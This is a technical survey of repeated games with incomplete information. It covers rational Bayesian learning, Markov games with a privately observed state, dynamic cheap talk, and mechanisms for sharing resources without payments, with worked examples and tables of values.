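In the reputation models, one player has a secret and the others learn about it, whereas in Kalai and Lehrer's (1993) *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* all players learn about one another. Each player knows only his or her own payoffs and starts with a belief about the others' strategies for the infinitely repeated game. Each plays a best response to that belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. Players do not assume that the others are rational or that play is in equilibrium.

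The theorem requires one condition, *absolute continuity*, which means that players must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under actual play, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. This holds if each player's belief contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it is a mixture that gives the true strategies some positive weight λ. Under absolute continuity, each player's forecasts of future play eventually become accurate. From some round on, actual play is close to that of an *ε-equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. Play need not settle on one equilibrium.

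The forecasts improve for the same reason that the number of surprises is limited. The true strategies never give any course of play more than 1/λ times the probability that the player's belief gives it. Over an infinite game, the total forecasting error, measured by relative entropy (the average logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities), is therefore at most ln(1/λ), which is 4.6 for λ = 1/100. If there are two actions, a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 to this total, so such forecasts occur in at most 230 rounds on average. In 2011, Olivier Gossner also used an entropy argument to give short proofs of the reputation bounds.

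Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect forever, switching earlier if their opponent defects first. Each gives every possible round positive probability. Given these beliefs, player 1 finds it best to defect from round 10, and player 2 plans to defect from round 20. Player 1 defects in round 10, player 2 responds by defecting, and from then on both correctly expect defection forever. Both priors contained a grain of truth, and play has reached an equilibrium. But it is not the equilibrium the players would have wanted, so learning in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome.

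Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must come to resemble an exact equilibrium and not just an approximate one, and *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy 2015) shows that it need not. Levy's game has six players, who all coordinate on a good outcome in nearly every round. On rare occasions, four of them face a closely balanced choice, and each mistakenly puts a tiny probability on a fifth player doing something unexpected. A mistake of size d³ is enough to justify changing the probability with which they choose an action from 1/2 to 1/2 + d. If d is proportional to 1/√n on the nth such occasion, the mistakes have a finite sum, so the beliefs keep their grain of truth. The squares of the deviations have an infinite sum, however, so an observer with an unlimited record of play could always distinguish it from that of any exact equilibrium. Over any fixed number of rounds the difference does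 vanish, as Kalai and Lehrer had shown. Levy's payoffs are specially constructed, and it remained open whether the same can happen in typical games or with only two players.

### Can a prior contain the truth?

A more basic objection is that the theorem's condition may be impossible to meet. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's belief, and each player's belief must allow for the other's strategy. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that these two requirements tend to conflict.

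In matching pennies, a player can end up playing a sequence that the opponent's beliefs rule out, even when those beliefs are broad. Each round, two players show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player expects the other to follow a fixed pattern and gives positive probability to every pattern that a computer program could generate. If both players' actual sequences were among these patterns, both would learn to predict the other and win nearly every round, which is impossible because only one can win each round. So at least one player must be playing a sequence that no program generates and that the other has ruled out. Enlarging the set of patterns doesn't solve the problem, because the best responses tend to fall outside the larger set as well.

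Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that randomizing does not avoid the contradiction in the previous paragraph, even though two players who toss fair coins can predict each other's odds perfectly. In their argument, each player gets a tiny private bonus for showing heads, drawn from a continuous range. A player is willing to toss a coin only if the forecast of the opponent's odds exactly balances the bonus. For almost every bonus it doesn't, so the player strictly prefers one side and the play stops being random. If both players could predict that, the contradiction would return, so at least one of them fails to learn, whatever the priors were. Levy also cites work by Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico, who object that the condition holds only in exceptional cases and requires too much coordination between beliefs that players supposedly formed on their own.

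One reply is that Harsanyi's model already guarantees the grain of truth. If each player's payoffs come from a finite or countable list of types with known odds, and the players are in equilibrium given those odds, then every type that actually occurs had a positive probability from the start. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies without further conditions, and the reputation models are of this kind. But the reply assumes an equilibrium of the larger game from the outset, so it still assumes the coordination that Miller and Sanchirico object to, now in the larger game. It also doesn't answer Foster and Young, whose bonuses come from a continuum, because the theorem can fail for such type spaces, as Levy notes.

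Another reply is that the grain-of-truth condition is stronger than necessary, although the forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* wrongly presents it as essential for learning. Suppose player 1 shows heads at random 60 per cent of the time, and player 2 starts out thinking every percentage equally likely. Player 2 gives probability zero to the exact figure of 60, and hence to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 60 per cent, but player 2's forecasts still approach it. Giving some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth is enough here. Alvaro Sandroni and others have proved versions of the convergence theorem under weaker conditions of this kind, and *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity* pursues the same aim with players who are only nearly rational.

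Most of these cases seem to require giving up perfect optimization, and Foster and Young's example suggests why. The no-regret rules that follow from Blackwell's theorem depart further from perfect optimization and use no prior at all.

### Predicting play without learning the type

A player can learn to forecast another's actions accurately without learning that player's type. The firm that always makes a high effort convinces its customers that the next effort will be high, but not necessarily that it is the committed type. If customers expect the ordinary firm to behave in the same way, they learn nothing about its type from high effort, and the probability they assign to the committed type stays at 1/100 after a million rounds if it started there. Similarly, the chain store's early rivals know exactly how it would respond if they entered, but learn nothing about why it would respond that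 way.

The optimal strategies of Aumann and Maschler have this property by design. In the corner game, player 2 can forecast the odds of Top perfectly and never learns the state. In the three-column game, player 2 can predict every row after the first but remains unsure of the state. The same can happen with strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, player 1 never learns that player 2 had planned to cooperate until round 20, because play never gets there.

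Kalai and Lehrer show that in Bayesian games where each player's payoff depends only on his or her own type, players in equilibrium eventually behave almost as if they knew one another's payoffs, even if they never discover them. The restriction on payoffs is important, and in 2020 Harry Pei studied what happens when opponents also care about a player's type. Wolitzky illustrates the problem with a restaurant whose customers want to eat there only if the cook is both talented and hard-working. A talented cook who works hard every day will persuade customers to expect hard work, but perhaps not talent, if they think an untalented cook would do the same.

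In such games the Stackelberg guarantee can fail for some types, however patient they are. Pei found that it holds again if customers have only two choices and payoffs make hard work always evidence of talent. This requires that more talented cooks find working hard and having customers relatively more attractive, and that customers value a visit more when talent and effort are higher. Customers who see a record of hard work then learn what to expect and also think better of the cook's talent.

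## Private information that changes over time

In Aumann and Maschler's model the state never changes, but many private facts do, such as a firm's costs, a trader's stock or a patient's condition. Suppose the state follows a *Markov chain*, a random process in which tomorrow's state depends only on today's, and player 1 alone sees the current state at the start of each round. Both players know the odds of every change, neither can influence the state, and the rest of the model is as before. Renault (2006), in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, proved that every zero-sum game of this kind has a uniform value.

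### What still counts as revealing

Suppose the state is either a or b and switches with probability 1/3 after each round. If player 2 learns that the state is a, the probability of a is 2/3 in the next round, then 5/9, then 14/27, and it soon comes close to 1/2. A row that reveals the current state therefore helps player 2 for only a few rounds.

Renault calls a strategy non-revealing if it never changes what player 2 believes about the long-run behaviour of the chain. Such a strategy may still depend heavily on the current state. Player 1 can therefore often use the information without revealing it, which was impossible in the original model.

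Suppose the chain also has a third state, c, which never changes and cannot be reached from a or b. Whether the state is c is then permanent information, and player 1 must be as careful about revealing it as in the original model. Player 1 can more freely use the knowledge of whether the state is currently a or b, because that can change. But if the state strictly alternates between a and b, the timing is also permanent information. A player 2 who identifies the state once knows it in every later round, and the game is equivalent to one with a fixed state and a stage game two rounds long.

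With this definition the theorem keeps its old form. Let w be the value of the game in which player 1 may use only non-revealing strategies. The uniform value is cav w at player 2's initial belief about the chain's long-run behaviour. The drawback is that w is the value of a game that lasts forever, whereas u was the value of a single average table. If the chain can get from every state to every other and has no fixed cycle, player 1 has nothing permanent to hide. Every strategy is then non-revealing, so w is the value of the original game and the formula is a tautology.

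In that case it is at least easy to prove that the value exists. Player 1 plays an optimal strategy for N rounds, ignores the state for a much shorter period while player 2's belief returns to its long-run level, and starts again. Player 2 restarts an optimal N-round strategy every N rounds, as with a fixed state. Neither player's guarantee depends on the starting belief, so the value does not depend on it. Renault proved that player 2 has an optimal strategy but left open whether player 1 has one. *Existence of optimal strategies in Markov games with incomplete information* (Neyman, 2008) showed that both players have optimal strategies, by reducing these games to ones with a fixed state.

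### The corner game with a moving state

Let α be the probability that the state stays the same from one round to the next, and let both states of the corner game be equally likely at the start. With α = 1 the state is fixed and the value is 1/4. With α = 1/2 the state is drawn afresh each round, so knowing past states doesn't help Player 2 predict the current one. Player 1 can therefore play the row that fits the state every time and earn 1/2 against either column.

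For α between 1/2 and 1, player 1 earns 1 − α by always playing the row that fits the current state. Player 2 knows the previous state, which still holds with probability α, and picks the column that gives a payoff only in the other state. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues studied a more careful plan in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (2005). Let m be the probability that player 2 currently assigns to the less likely state.

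1. In the less likely state, player 1 plays the fitting row for certain.
2. In the more likely state, player 1 plays the fitting row with probability m/(1 − m) and the other row otherwise.

Each state and its fitting row then occur together with probability m, so player 1 earns m against either column. Player 1 cannot guarantee more in a single round, because player 2 can always choose the column that gives player 1 a payoff only in the less likely state.

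Suppose α = 2/3 and player 2 has just learned that the state was a. The probability of a is now 2/3, so m is 1/3. Player 1 plays Bottom in state b and tosses a coin between the rows in state a, which earns 1/3 on average. Top appears with probability 1/3 and reveals state a, so the next belief is again 2/3. Bottom appears with probability 2/3 and leaves the two states equally likely. When the belief is 1/2, player 1 plays the row that fits the state, which earns 1/2 on average and reveals the state, so the next belief is 2/3 or 1/3. Over time the belief is 2/3 or 1/3 in three rounds out of five and 1/2 in the other two, so player 1 averages 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4.

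The general formula takes a few more steps.

1. With probability m, player 1's row proves that the more likely state holds, and m is 1 − α in the next round.
2. With probability 1 − m, the other row appears. The state that was more likely then has probability (1 − 2m)/(1 − m), and in the next round it has probability [α(1 − 2m) + (1 − α)m]/(1 − m).
3. If α is at most 2/3, this last figure never exceeds 1/2, so it is the new m. Averaging the two cases gives an expected m of α − (4α − 2)m in the next round.
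4. The long-run average payoff v must therefore satisfy v = α − (4α − 2)v, which gives v = α/(4α − 1).

Player 2 can hold player 1 to this amount by remembering only player 1's last row. After Top, player 2 plays Right with probability 2α/(4α − 1), and after Bottom plays Left with the same probability. Suppose α is 2/3, so that this probability is 4/5, and the state is a and the last row was Top. Player 1 can play Top for an expected payoff of 1/5 in this round, or play Bottom, earn nothing now and face Left with probability 4/5 in the next round. The two options are worth the same in the long run. The strategy holds player 1 to α/(4α − 1) for every α above 1/2, so this amount is an upper limit on the value even where the value is lower.

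### Why high persistence is hard

When α is above 2/3, step 3 fails because the state that was more likely can remain more likely after a row that does not prove the state, so the last row no longer tells player 2 enough. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, picture player 2's belief as a position on a ladder. It moves to the bottom rung whenever player 1 plays a row that proves the state, and climbs one rung after every other row. Player 1's average payoff equals the share of rounds spent on the bottom rung. The ladder can have infinitely many rungs, the beliefs on them jump back and forth over 1/2 in a pattern that changes irregularly with α, and player 2 needs a separate mix of columns for each rung.

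Bressaud and Quas proved that Hörner and colleagues' plan remains optimal up to α = 0.719, and found a better plan at α ≈ 0.733. Numerical tests suggest that the original plan stays optimal up to about 0.732. It is also optimal at isolated higher values of α, such as α ≈ 0.759, where the beliefs take only four values and Hörner and colleagues could calculate the value of the game exactly.

| α | Ignore the state | Always play the fitting row | Hörner and colleagues' plan | Value |
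|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 0.759 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.248 | above 0.25, at most 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.9 the plan does slightly worse than ignoring the state, because it takes as much as it can in each round regardless of what that reveals. Ignoring the state is not optimal either. Suppose player 1 uses the 60/40 plan for one round, earning 0.30 instead of 0.25, and then ignores the state. If the state were fixed, player 2's belief would stay at 0.6 or 0.4, and player 1 would lose 0.01 in every later round. With α = 0.9 the belief drifts back towards 1/2, so the later losses add up to less than 0.02, and player 1 can then use the 60/40 plan again.

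Renault still listed the exact value at 0.9 as an open question in 2018, and nobody appears to have found a formula for it since. Hörner and colleagues had already plotted numerical estimates of the value across this range.

### Disclosing again and again

With a fixed state, player 1 can make every disclosure at the start. If the state changes over time, player 2's belief drifts away from where player 1 put it. In the three-column game, player 1 wants that belief at 1/4 or 3/4. If the state persists with probability 0.99 each round, a belief of 3/4 drifts to 0.745 by the next round, and player 1 can split it into 3/4 with weight 0.99 and 1/4 with weight 0.01. To do this, player 1 keeps playing Top and occasionally switches to Bottom, with a probability that depends on the state. This guarantees 1 per round forever, as much as with a fixed state, but player 1 must keep disclosing information.

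*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) conjectures that optimal play has this form more generally when there are two states and the rounds follow one another quickly. Under this conjecture, the possible beliefs divide into intervals. In some of them player 1 discloses nothing, and in the others player 1 discloses enough to keep player 2's belief out of the interval, because continuing there without disclosure would give player 1 a low payoff.

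The informed player may also influence the state, as a firm does when it invests to lower its costs. Renault (2018), in *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, proved that the uniform value still exists if player 1 always knows the state and what player 2 has observed, and player 2's actions do not affect how the state changes. The uniform value may not exist if the uninformed player controls the changes, as Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille showed with a related game in 2004.

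### Private states on both sides

In Gensbittel and Renault's model, each player privately observes one of two independent chains. The values of the T-round games converge as T grows. The limit solves the two equations in Mertens and Zamir's theorem, with u replaced by the limit value of a game in which neither player may reveal anything about the long-run behaviour of their own chain.

With fixed private states, the contest to disclose last could leave the infinite game without a uniform value. If both chains can get from every state to every other and have no fixed cycle, disclosing last gives no lasting advantage, and the uniform value exists whatever the initial beliefs. In Mertens and Zamir's example, even a one-in-a-million chance per round that each private state switches would restore the uniform value. The players would have to be extremely patient for that to matter, since a disclosure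 would stay useful for around a million rounds. Calculating the value is no easier than with one chain.

### When patience does not help

When the state is fixed, the informed player does worse as the game gets longer or the players become more patient. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, extends this to a state that follows a Markov chain, provided the chain starts from its long-run distribution. The discounted value then never rises as the discount factor δ rises. Shaiderman proves this first for a sender who commits to a rule for sending messages, as in Bayesian persuasion, and then for Renault's games.

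The proof replaces discounting with random forgetting. Suppose that in every round player 2 forgets all earlier play with probability 1 − δ. Each time this happens, player 2's belief returns to the long-run distribution and the game starts again, so player 1's average payoff per round equals the value of the game with discount factor δ. A lower δ makes player 2 forget more often, which cannot hurt player 1, who has the private information.

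The starting condition is necessary. In the corner game with α = 2/3, suppose both players know that the first state is a. A player 1 who cares only about the first round gets 0, because player 2 plays Right, but a very patient player 1 gets close to 0.4.

Shaiderman also shows that the discounted value approaches its limit quickly if the chain can get from every state to every other and has no fixed cycle. The gap shrinks faster than (1 − δ) raised to any power below 1, whereas the known bound for a fixed state is of order √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, ignoring constants, √(1 − δ) is 0.01 and 1 − δ is 0.0001. The constants depend on the chain, however, and a state that hardly ever changes behaves like a fixed one until the players are very patient.

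### Advice about a changing state

In a *dynamic sender–receiver game*, player 1 only sends messages, and the payoffs depend on the state and on player 2's actions. Renault, Solan and Vieille characterized the equilibrium payoffs of such games in 2013 for Markov chains in which the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it.

With a fixed state, the saver could believe the adviser with the large commission on Fund A only if there was a rebate. Suppose instead that the better fund changes from month to month and each is better half the time. The saver can divide time into blocks of 100 months and follow at most 50 recommendations of each fund per block, buying the other fund once a quota is full. Recommending Fund A when Fund B is better still gains the adviser 1, but it uses up a recommendation that the adviser will want in a month when Fund A is better, and the adviser loses 3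 by not having it then. Honest advice is therefore the adviser's best plan even without a rebate. The quotas force some mistakes near the end of a block, in about four months out of a hundred if the months are independent, and in a smaller share of months if the blocks are longer.

The saver cannot catch every lie by counting, because the adviser could invent a second process with the same statistical behaviour as the real one and report on that instead. An equilibrium therefore has to make such inventions unprofitable. They are unprofitable here, since reports unrelated to the truth would earn the adviser an average of 2 instead of 2.5.

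The saver's threat works even if the adviser cannot see which fund the saver buys. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, Jain (2026) studies the case where the sender never sees what the receiver does, as when a doctor cannot tell whether a patient takes the medicine. The main result uses a single round in which the sender may lie only in ways that leave the frequency of each message unchanged. When the players are very patient, every equilibrium payoff of that round, and every average of such payoffs, is possible in the long game.

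In one of Jain's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good, with equal probability. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be the good one. In a single conversation without commitment, the think tank can get at most 1, because it would always send whichever message gave it the higher payoff. If it could commit to a rule, it would recommend reform 2 two thirds of the time, be right in three quarters of those cases, and get 5/3. Over many rounds, a quota of two thirds for reform 2 gives the same payoff. The think tank's payoff depends only on how often the lawmaker adopts each reform, so once the quota fixes those frequencies, the think tank gains nothing by lying.

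If the state tends to persist, the receiver can sometimes do better by checking pairs of messages than by only counting single messages. In another of Jain's examples, the sender reports the state truthfully every other round and must repeat the same message in the round between. After any mismatch, the receiver ignores all later messages. This gives the receiver 7/3 per round, while no scheme based only on the frequencies of single messages gives more than 2. Checking pairs does not help if the state is drawn independently each round.

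The result depends on how strictly one defines equilibrium. When a quota is full, the lawmaker has to knowingly make a small mistake by ignoring a recommendation that is probably right. Jain's definition allows this because the loss per round becomes negligible in long blocks. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) required the receiver to act optimally after every history, in a model with independent draws and no feedback. Repetition then does not help a sender whose payoff is independent of the state, so the think tank's payoff would return to 1.

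## Why the results do not carry over directly to resource sharing

Quotas can keep an adviser honest about a state that changes from month to month. A similar problem arises when several people share something scarce, because each knows how urgently they need it today but whoever hands it out does not. For example, research groups share scientific equipment, food banks share donations, and departments of a company share computing power, often without paying for what they use.

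### The designer's problem

In *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) formalize the problem. A designer has one unit of a resource to give out in every round, and the same users want it each time.

1. Each user privately learns what the resource is worth to them in that round. The values are independent across users and rounds, and everyone knows the odds.
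2. Each user reports a value to the designer.
3. The designer gives the resource to one user or to nobody, following a rule chosen in advance. Such a rule is called a *mechanism*.
4. Everyone sees the reports and the allocation.

Each user wants to maximize their own total value, and the designer wants to maximize the sum of these totals. A designer who knew the true values would always give the resource to the user who values it most. This is the *first-best allocation*, and the designer tries to come close to it using only the users' reports.

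With payments the designer could achieve it exactly, because if the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, no bidder gains by misstating their value. But people often object to paying for shared resources. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives road pricing as an example. William Vickrey, who devised this kind of auction, proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952. Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, after protests and lawsuits, at a peak toll of $9 instead of the proposed $15.

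### What a single round allows

Suppose two users each value the resource at 1 or 5 with equal probability in every round. The first-best allocation yields 5 unless both values are 1, so it averages 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4 per round. Giving the resource to a random user averages 3.

Now suppose the designer trusts the reports, gives the resource to the user who reports the higher value and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. A user with a value of 1 who tells the truth wins only if the other user also reports 1 and the truthful user wins the toss. This has probability 1/4, so the expected payoff is 0.25. A user who reports 5 instead always wins against a report of 1 and wins half the time against a report of 5. The probability of winning rises to 3/4 and the expected payoff to 0.75, so lying gains the user 0.5.

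The table gives the average payoffs per round, first for user 1 and then for user 2.

| | User 2 is honest | User 2 always reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 is honest | 2, 2 | 1.25, 2.25 |
| User 1 always reports 5 | 2.25, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by always reporting 5, whatever the other does, but if both do so the total falls to 3, the same as under random allocation.

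No other single-round rule does better. A user wants the highest possible chance of getting the resource whether it is worth 1 or 5 to them, so they will send whichever report offers that chance. In equilibrium, the chance of winning therefore cannot depend on the user's value. Each user's expected payoff is then 3 times a fixed probability, and the two users' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 3. Blanchard and Jaillet write that the reports carry "virtually no information". At most, they can show whether a user's value is positive, zero or negative.

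Social choice theorists proved broader results of this kind from the 1970s on. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and an outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. In 1973 and 1975, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved one such result for rules that choose among three or more outcomes without using chance. If people may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient rules of this type are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite outcome always wins.

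Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1977. According to *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015), every strategy-proof rule is then a random choice among rules that respond to a single voter and rules that only choose between two fixed outcomes. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the only such rules that are also Pareto-efficient are *random dictatorships*, which pick a person at random and carry out that person's wishes. Aanund Hylland proved a version in 1980 for people who report how strongly they prefer each outcome and may be indifferent between some of them.

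Elokda, Censi and their co-authors apply Hylland's theorem to a highway with priority lanes. A controller who admits drivers at random is running a random dictatorship. If the controller tries to favour urgent trips on a single day, every driver reports the greatest possible urgency.

The theorems do not fit resource sharing exactly, because they assume that people may have any preferences over the outcomes, whereas users of a shared resource may care only about whether they get it themselves. With two users, there are also only two ways to give it out. The direct calculation settles the example without the theorems. Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement here, since taking the resource from anyone who wants it makes that person worse off. Even the random allocation satisfies it, though it loses 1 of the 4 available.

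Repetition helps because a user who exaggerates now can lose something in later rounds. If lies were visible, the two users could agree to be honest and, after any lie, to report 5 forever. A liar would gain 0.5 once, but their average payoff would fall from 2 to 1.5 in every later round, so the agreement would hold for any discount factor of at least 1/2. But lies are not visible, and the sharing problem also differs from the theory of repeated games in other ways.

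### Needs that change

If the two users' values were fixed, like the state in Aumann and Maschler's model, the limit for a single round would apply to the whole game. Each user's payoff would be a constant value times their share of the rounds, so both types would want the largest share, and no rule could average more than 3. Changing needs make the designer's problem easier, because a user can give up a round worth 1 in exchange for a round worth 5.

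Escobar and Toikka (2013) point out in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* that if values are independent across rounds, a folk theorem from 1994 implies that patient players can come arbitrarily close to the first best. If private facts never change, a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that in some games they cannot, however patient they are. Escobar and Toikka prove that patience is also enough when each player's private state follows its own Markov chain, provided the chain can get from every state to every other. But the patience required depends on the chain, and the possible payoffs may jump when the state stops changing altogether. A theorem about the long run may therefore be of little use to a designer whose users' needs last for years.

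The main lesson of the corner game, that player 1 should hide the state, also applies much less to resource sharing. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, use the corner game with a changing state as an example in which honest reporting fails. They find truthful equilibria much easier to obtain when each player's payoff depends only on that player's own private state, as it does in resource sharing. If needs are independent across rounds, a user who admits to a value of 5 today reveals nothing that others can exploit tomorrow.

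### A designer who writes the rules

Aumann and Maschler's theorems and the folk theorems are about how people will play a given game. In resource sharing, a designer chooses the game, including who reports what, what becomes public and how the reports determine the allocation. We can use the theorems to evaluate a proposed rule, but they do not identify the best one.

The designer may also be able to commit to a rule. Suppose a rule excludes a user for ten rounds after too many reports of 5, and in one of those rounds the excluded user reports 5 and the other user reports 1. If the reports are true, enforcing the exclusion in that round loses 4. A designer free to reconsider would lift the exclusion, and users who expected this would not fear being excluded. In a folk theorem, the punishment must itself be an equilibrium, so that the players who carry it out have no reason to stop. If the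 designer can commit, the punishment does not have to meet this condition.

Much of the work on sharing without payments assumes such commitment. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), Guo and Hörner study a principal who can supply one agent with a good in each round and commits at the start to a rule for doing so. They contrast this with work on agreements in which players trade favours using chips and nobody can commit. Commitment also simplifies the analysis, because a principal who is bound by a rule can, without loss of generality, consider only rules under which the agent reports truthfully. Players who cannot commit generally lack this shortcut, since someone who admits to a strong need today may fear that the others will use this against them later.

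### Too many equilibria

Sharing a resource is not a zero-sum game, because the total payoff depends on who gets the resource, so the relevant result is a folk theorem rather than a single value. In the two-user example, each user can secure 1.5 per round by always reporting 5. Even if lies were visible, patient users could end up with any total payoff from 3 to almost 4 per round.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, observe that one can read such a result optimistically, because repetition makes good outcomes possible, or pessimistically, because it can make the worst equilibrium worse. They add that with so many equilibria, the equilibrium concept loses much of its power to predict behaviour. In the two-user example, both users reporting 5 in every round remains an equilibrium for every discount factor.

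A designer can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs by choosing the rules well. In Escobar and Toikka's mechanism, a player who reports honestly is guaranteed nearly a target payoff, whatever the others do. No equilibrium can therefore give any player much less than the target. Because the target payoffs are efficient, no player can get much more unless another gets much less. All equilibrium payoffs are thus close to the target, and the designer does not need to know which equilibrium the players will choose.

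### Lies that look like the truth

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) raises the most direct objection to using folk theorems. The standard proofs rely on punishment, so players must be able to detect a deviation and identify who is responsible. Later versions of the theorems allow players to see others' actions only imperfectly. In resource sharing, however, reports are perfectly visible but the needs behind them are hidden. A user with a value of 1 who reports 5 does exactly what an honest user with a value of 5 would do, so Elokda and colleagues see no obvious way for others to notice the lie.

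A player's action can be the whole reporting plan, which specifies a report for each possible value. Different plans produce different frequencies of reports. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves the folk theorem for players who see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance. Its main condition is that the outcomes, over time, allow one player's deviation to be told from another's. The paper applies the theorem to mechanism design as well as to partnerships and cartels.

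There are three ways to deviate from honesty in the two-user example:

| Reporting plan | Share of rounds with a report of 5 | Average payoff against an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always report 5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Always report 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Report 5 when the value is 1, and 1 when it is 5 | 1/2 | 1 |

Always reporting 5 is the only profitable deviation, and the designer can detect it because the user reports 5 too often. The probability that an honest user reports 5 in twenty successive rounds is only about one in a million. The reversed plan produces the same frequencies as honesty, but it halves the user's payoff, so the designer doesn't need to deter it. Each report comes with a name, so the designer also knows whose frequency is too high.

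However, rare lies take a long time to detect. Suppose a user lies in one of every ten rounds in which their value is 1, and so reports 5 in 55 per cent of all rounds. Over 400 rounds, the share of 5s from an honest user has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the excess is only two standard deviations. By then the user has lied about 20 times and gained about 10 in total. Each lie lowers the other user's payoff by 1.5 on average, so their combined payoff is about 20 lower than under honesty.

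The designer can make honest reporting optimal without catching liars. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille show that one can analyse these repeated games as a collection of one-round games in which changes in future payoffs act as payments. Reporting 5 instead of 1 raises a user's chance of winning by 1/2, which is worth 0.5 to a user with a value of 1 and 2.5 to a user with a value of 5. If reporting 5 also shifts between 0.5 and 2.5 of expected future payoff to the other user, both types do best by reporting honestly.

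So the folk theorem does apply under Blanchard and Jaillet's assumptions, and they conclude from it that patient users can come arbitrarily close to the first-best allocation. Elokda and colleagues concede that, in principle, one could detect dishonesty over time if the same few users kept meeting and everyone knew how their needs arise. Their objection concerns large systems, in which strangers meet once and nobody keeps individual records.

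### Large populations and unknown odds

In the model of Elokda and colleagues, each round randomly matches two users, such as two cars at an intersection, from a large population. Folk theorems also exist for random matching if every player carries a visible label showing whether they have offended in the past. But a label can record only what others can observe, and they cannot observe whether a claim of urgency is false.

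Large numbers of players make cooperation harder even when only their actions are hidden. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) studies how the number of players N, the discount factor δ and the informativeness K of a public signal jointly determine whether cooperation is possible. K measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the players' actions.

- The average player's influence on the signal is at most of order √(K/N).
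- The response of future payoffs to the signal is at most of order 1/√(1 − δ).
- The average incentive to cooperate is therefore at most of order √(K/((1 − δ)N)).

If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, players behave almost as if each round were the last. To keep this ratio the same, a population 100 times as large needs a signal with about 100 times as much information, or a value of 1 − δ about 100 times smaller. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K instead shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds, and it is enough to publicly reveal the actions of a few randomly chosen players each round. Punishing everyone whenever the total contribution is too low works much worse, since 1/(1 − δ) must then grow roughly exponentially with the number of players.

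This is less of an obstacle for a designer who receives every report by name, because the information then grows with the population. It is more of an obstacle if the designer publishes or keeps only totals. If 10,000 honest users each have even odds of having a value of 5, about 5,000 report 5 in each round, with a standard deviation of 50. One liar adds at most one report to this total. Pai and colleagues analyse such signals using *differential privacy*, a condition under which a change in one player's action hardly changes the odds of any signal. With a fixed discount factor and sufficiently private signals, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of approximate equilibria of the single round. In the sharing example, users would then almost always report 5.

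The frequency test also assumes that the designer knows how often each user has an urgent need. Suppose some users have a value of 5 in 80 per cent of rounds and others in 50 per cent. A user of the second type who exaggerates looks the same as an honest user of the first. The frequency of urgent needs is then a fixed private fact that users of either type want to overstate, so the difficulty with permanent types returns even though needs change from round to round. In Csóka's (2026) *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, the designer applies the same bidding rule to every group of users without asking how often they have urgent needs. Each user's frequency of need affects only how that user bids.

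### How much a given number of rounds loses

Even where the folk theorem applies, it only describes the limit as patience or the number of rounds grows. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that it gives neither the loss over a given horizon nor a rule that keeps the loss small. They calculate how quickly the best mechanism without payments approaches the first best. The table gives the order of the loss per round, ignoring constants and, in some entries, logarithms.

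| Users' values | T rounds | Discount factor δ |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded values | at most 1/√T | at most √(1 − δ) |
| A few possible values, usually | 1/√T | √(1 − δ) |
| A continuous range, with density bounded above and below | 1/T | 1 − δ |
| Frequent exact ties for the highest value | 1/T | at most (1 − δ)e^(−c/√(1 − δ)) |

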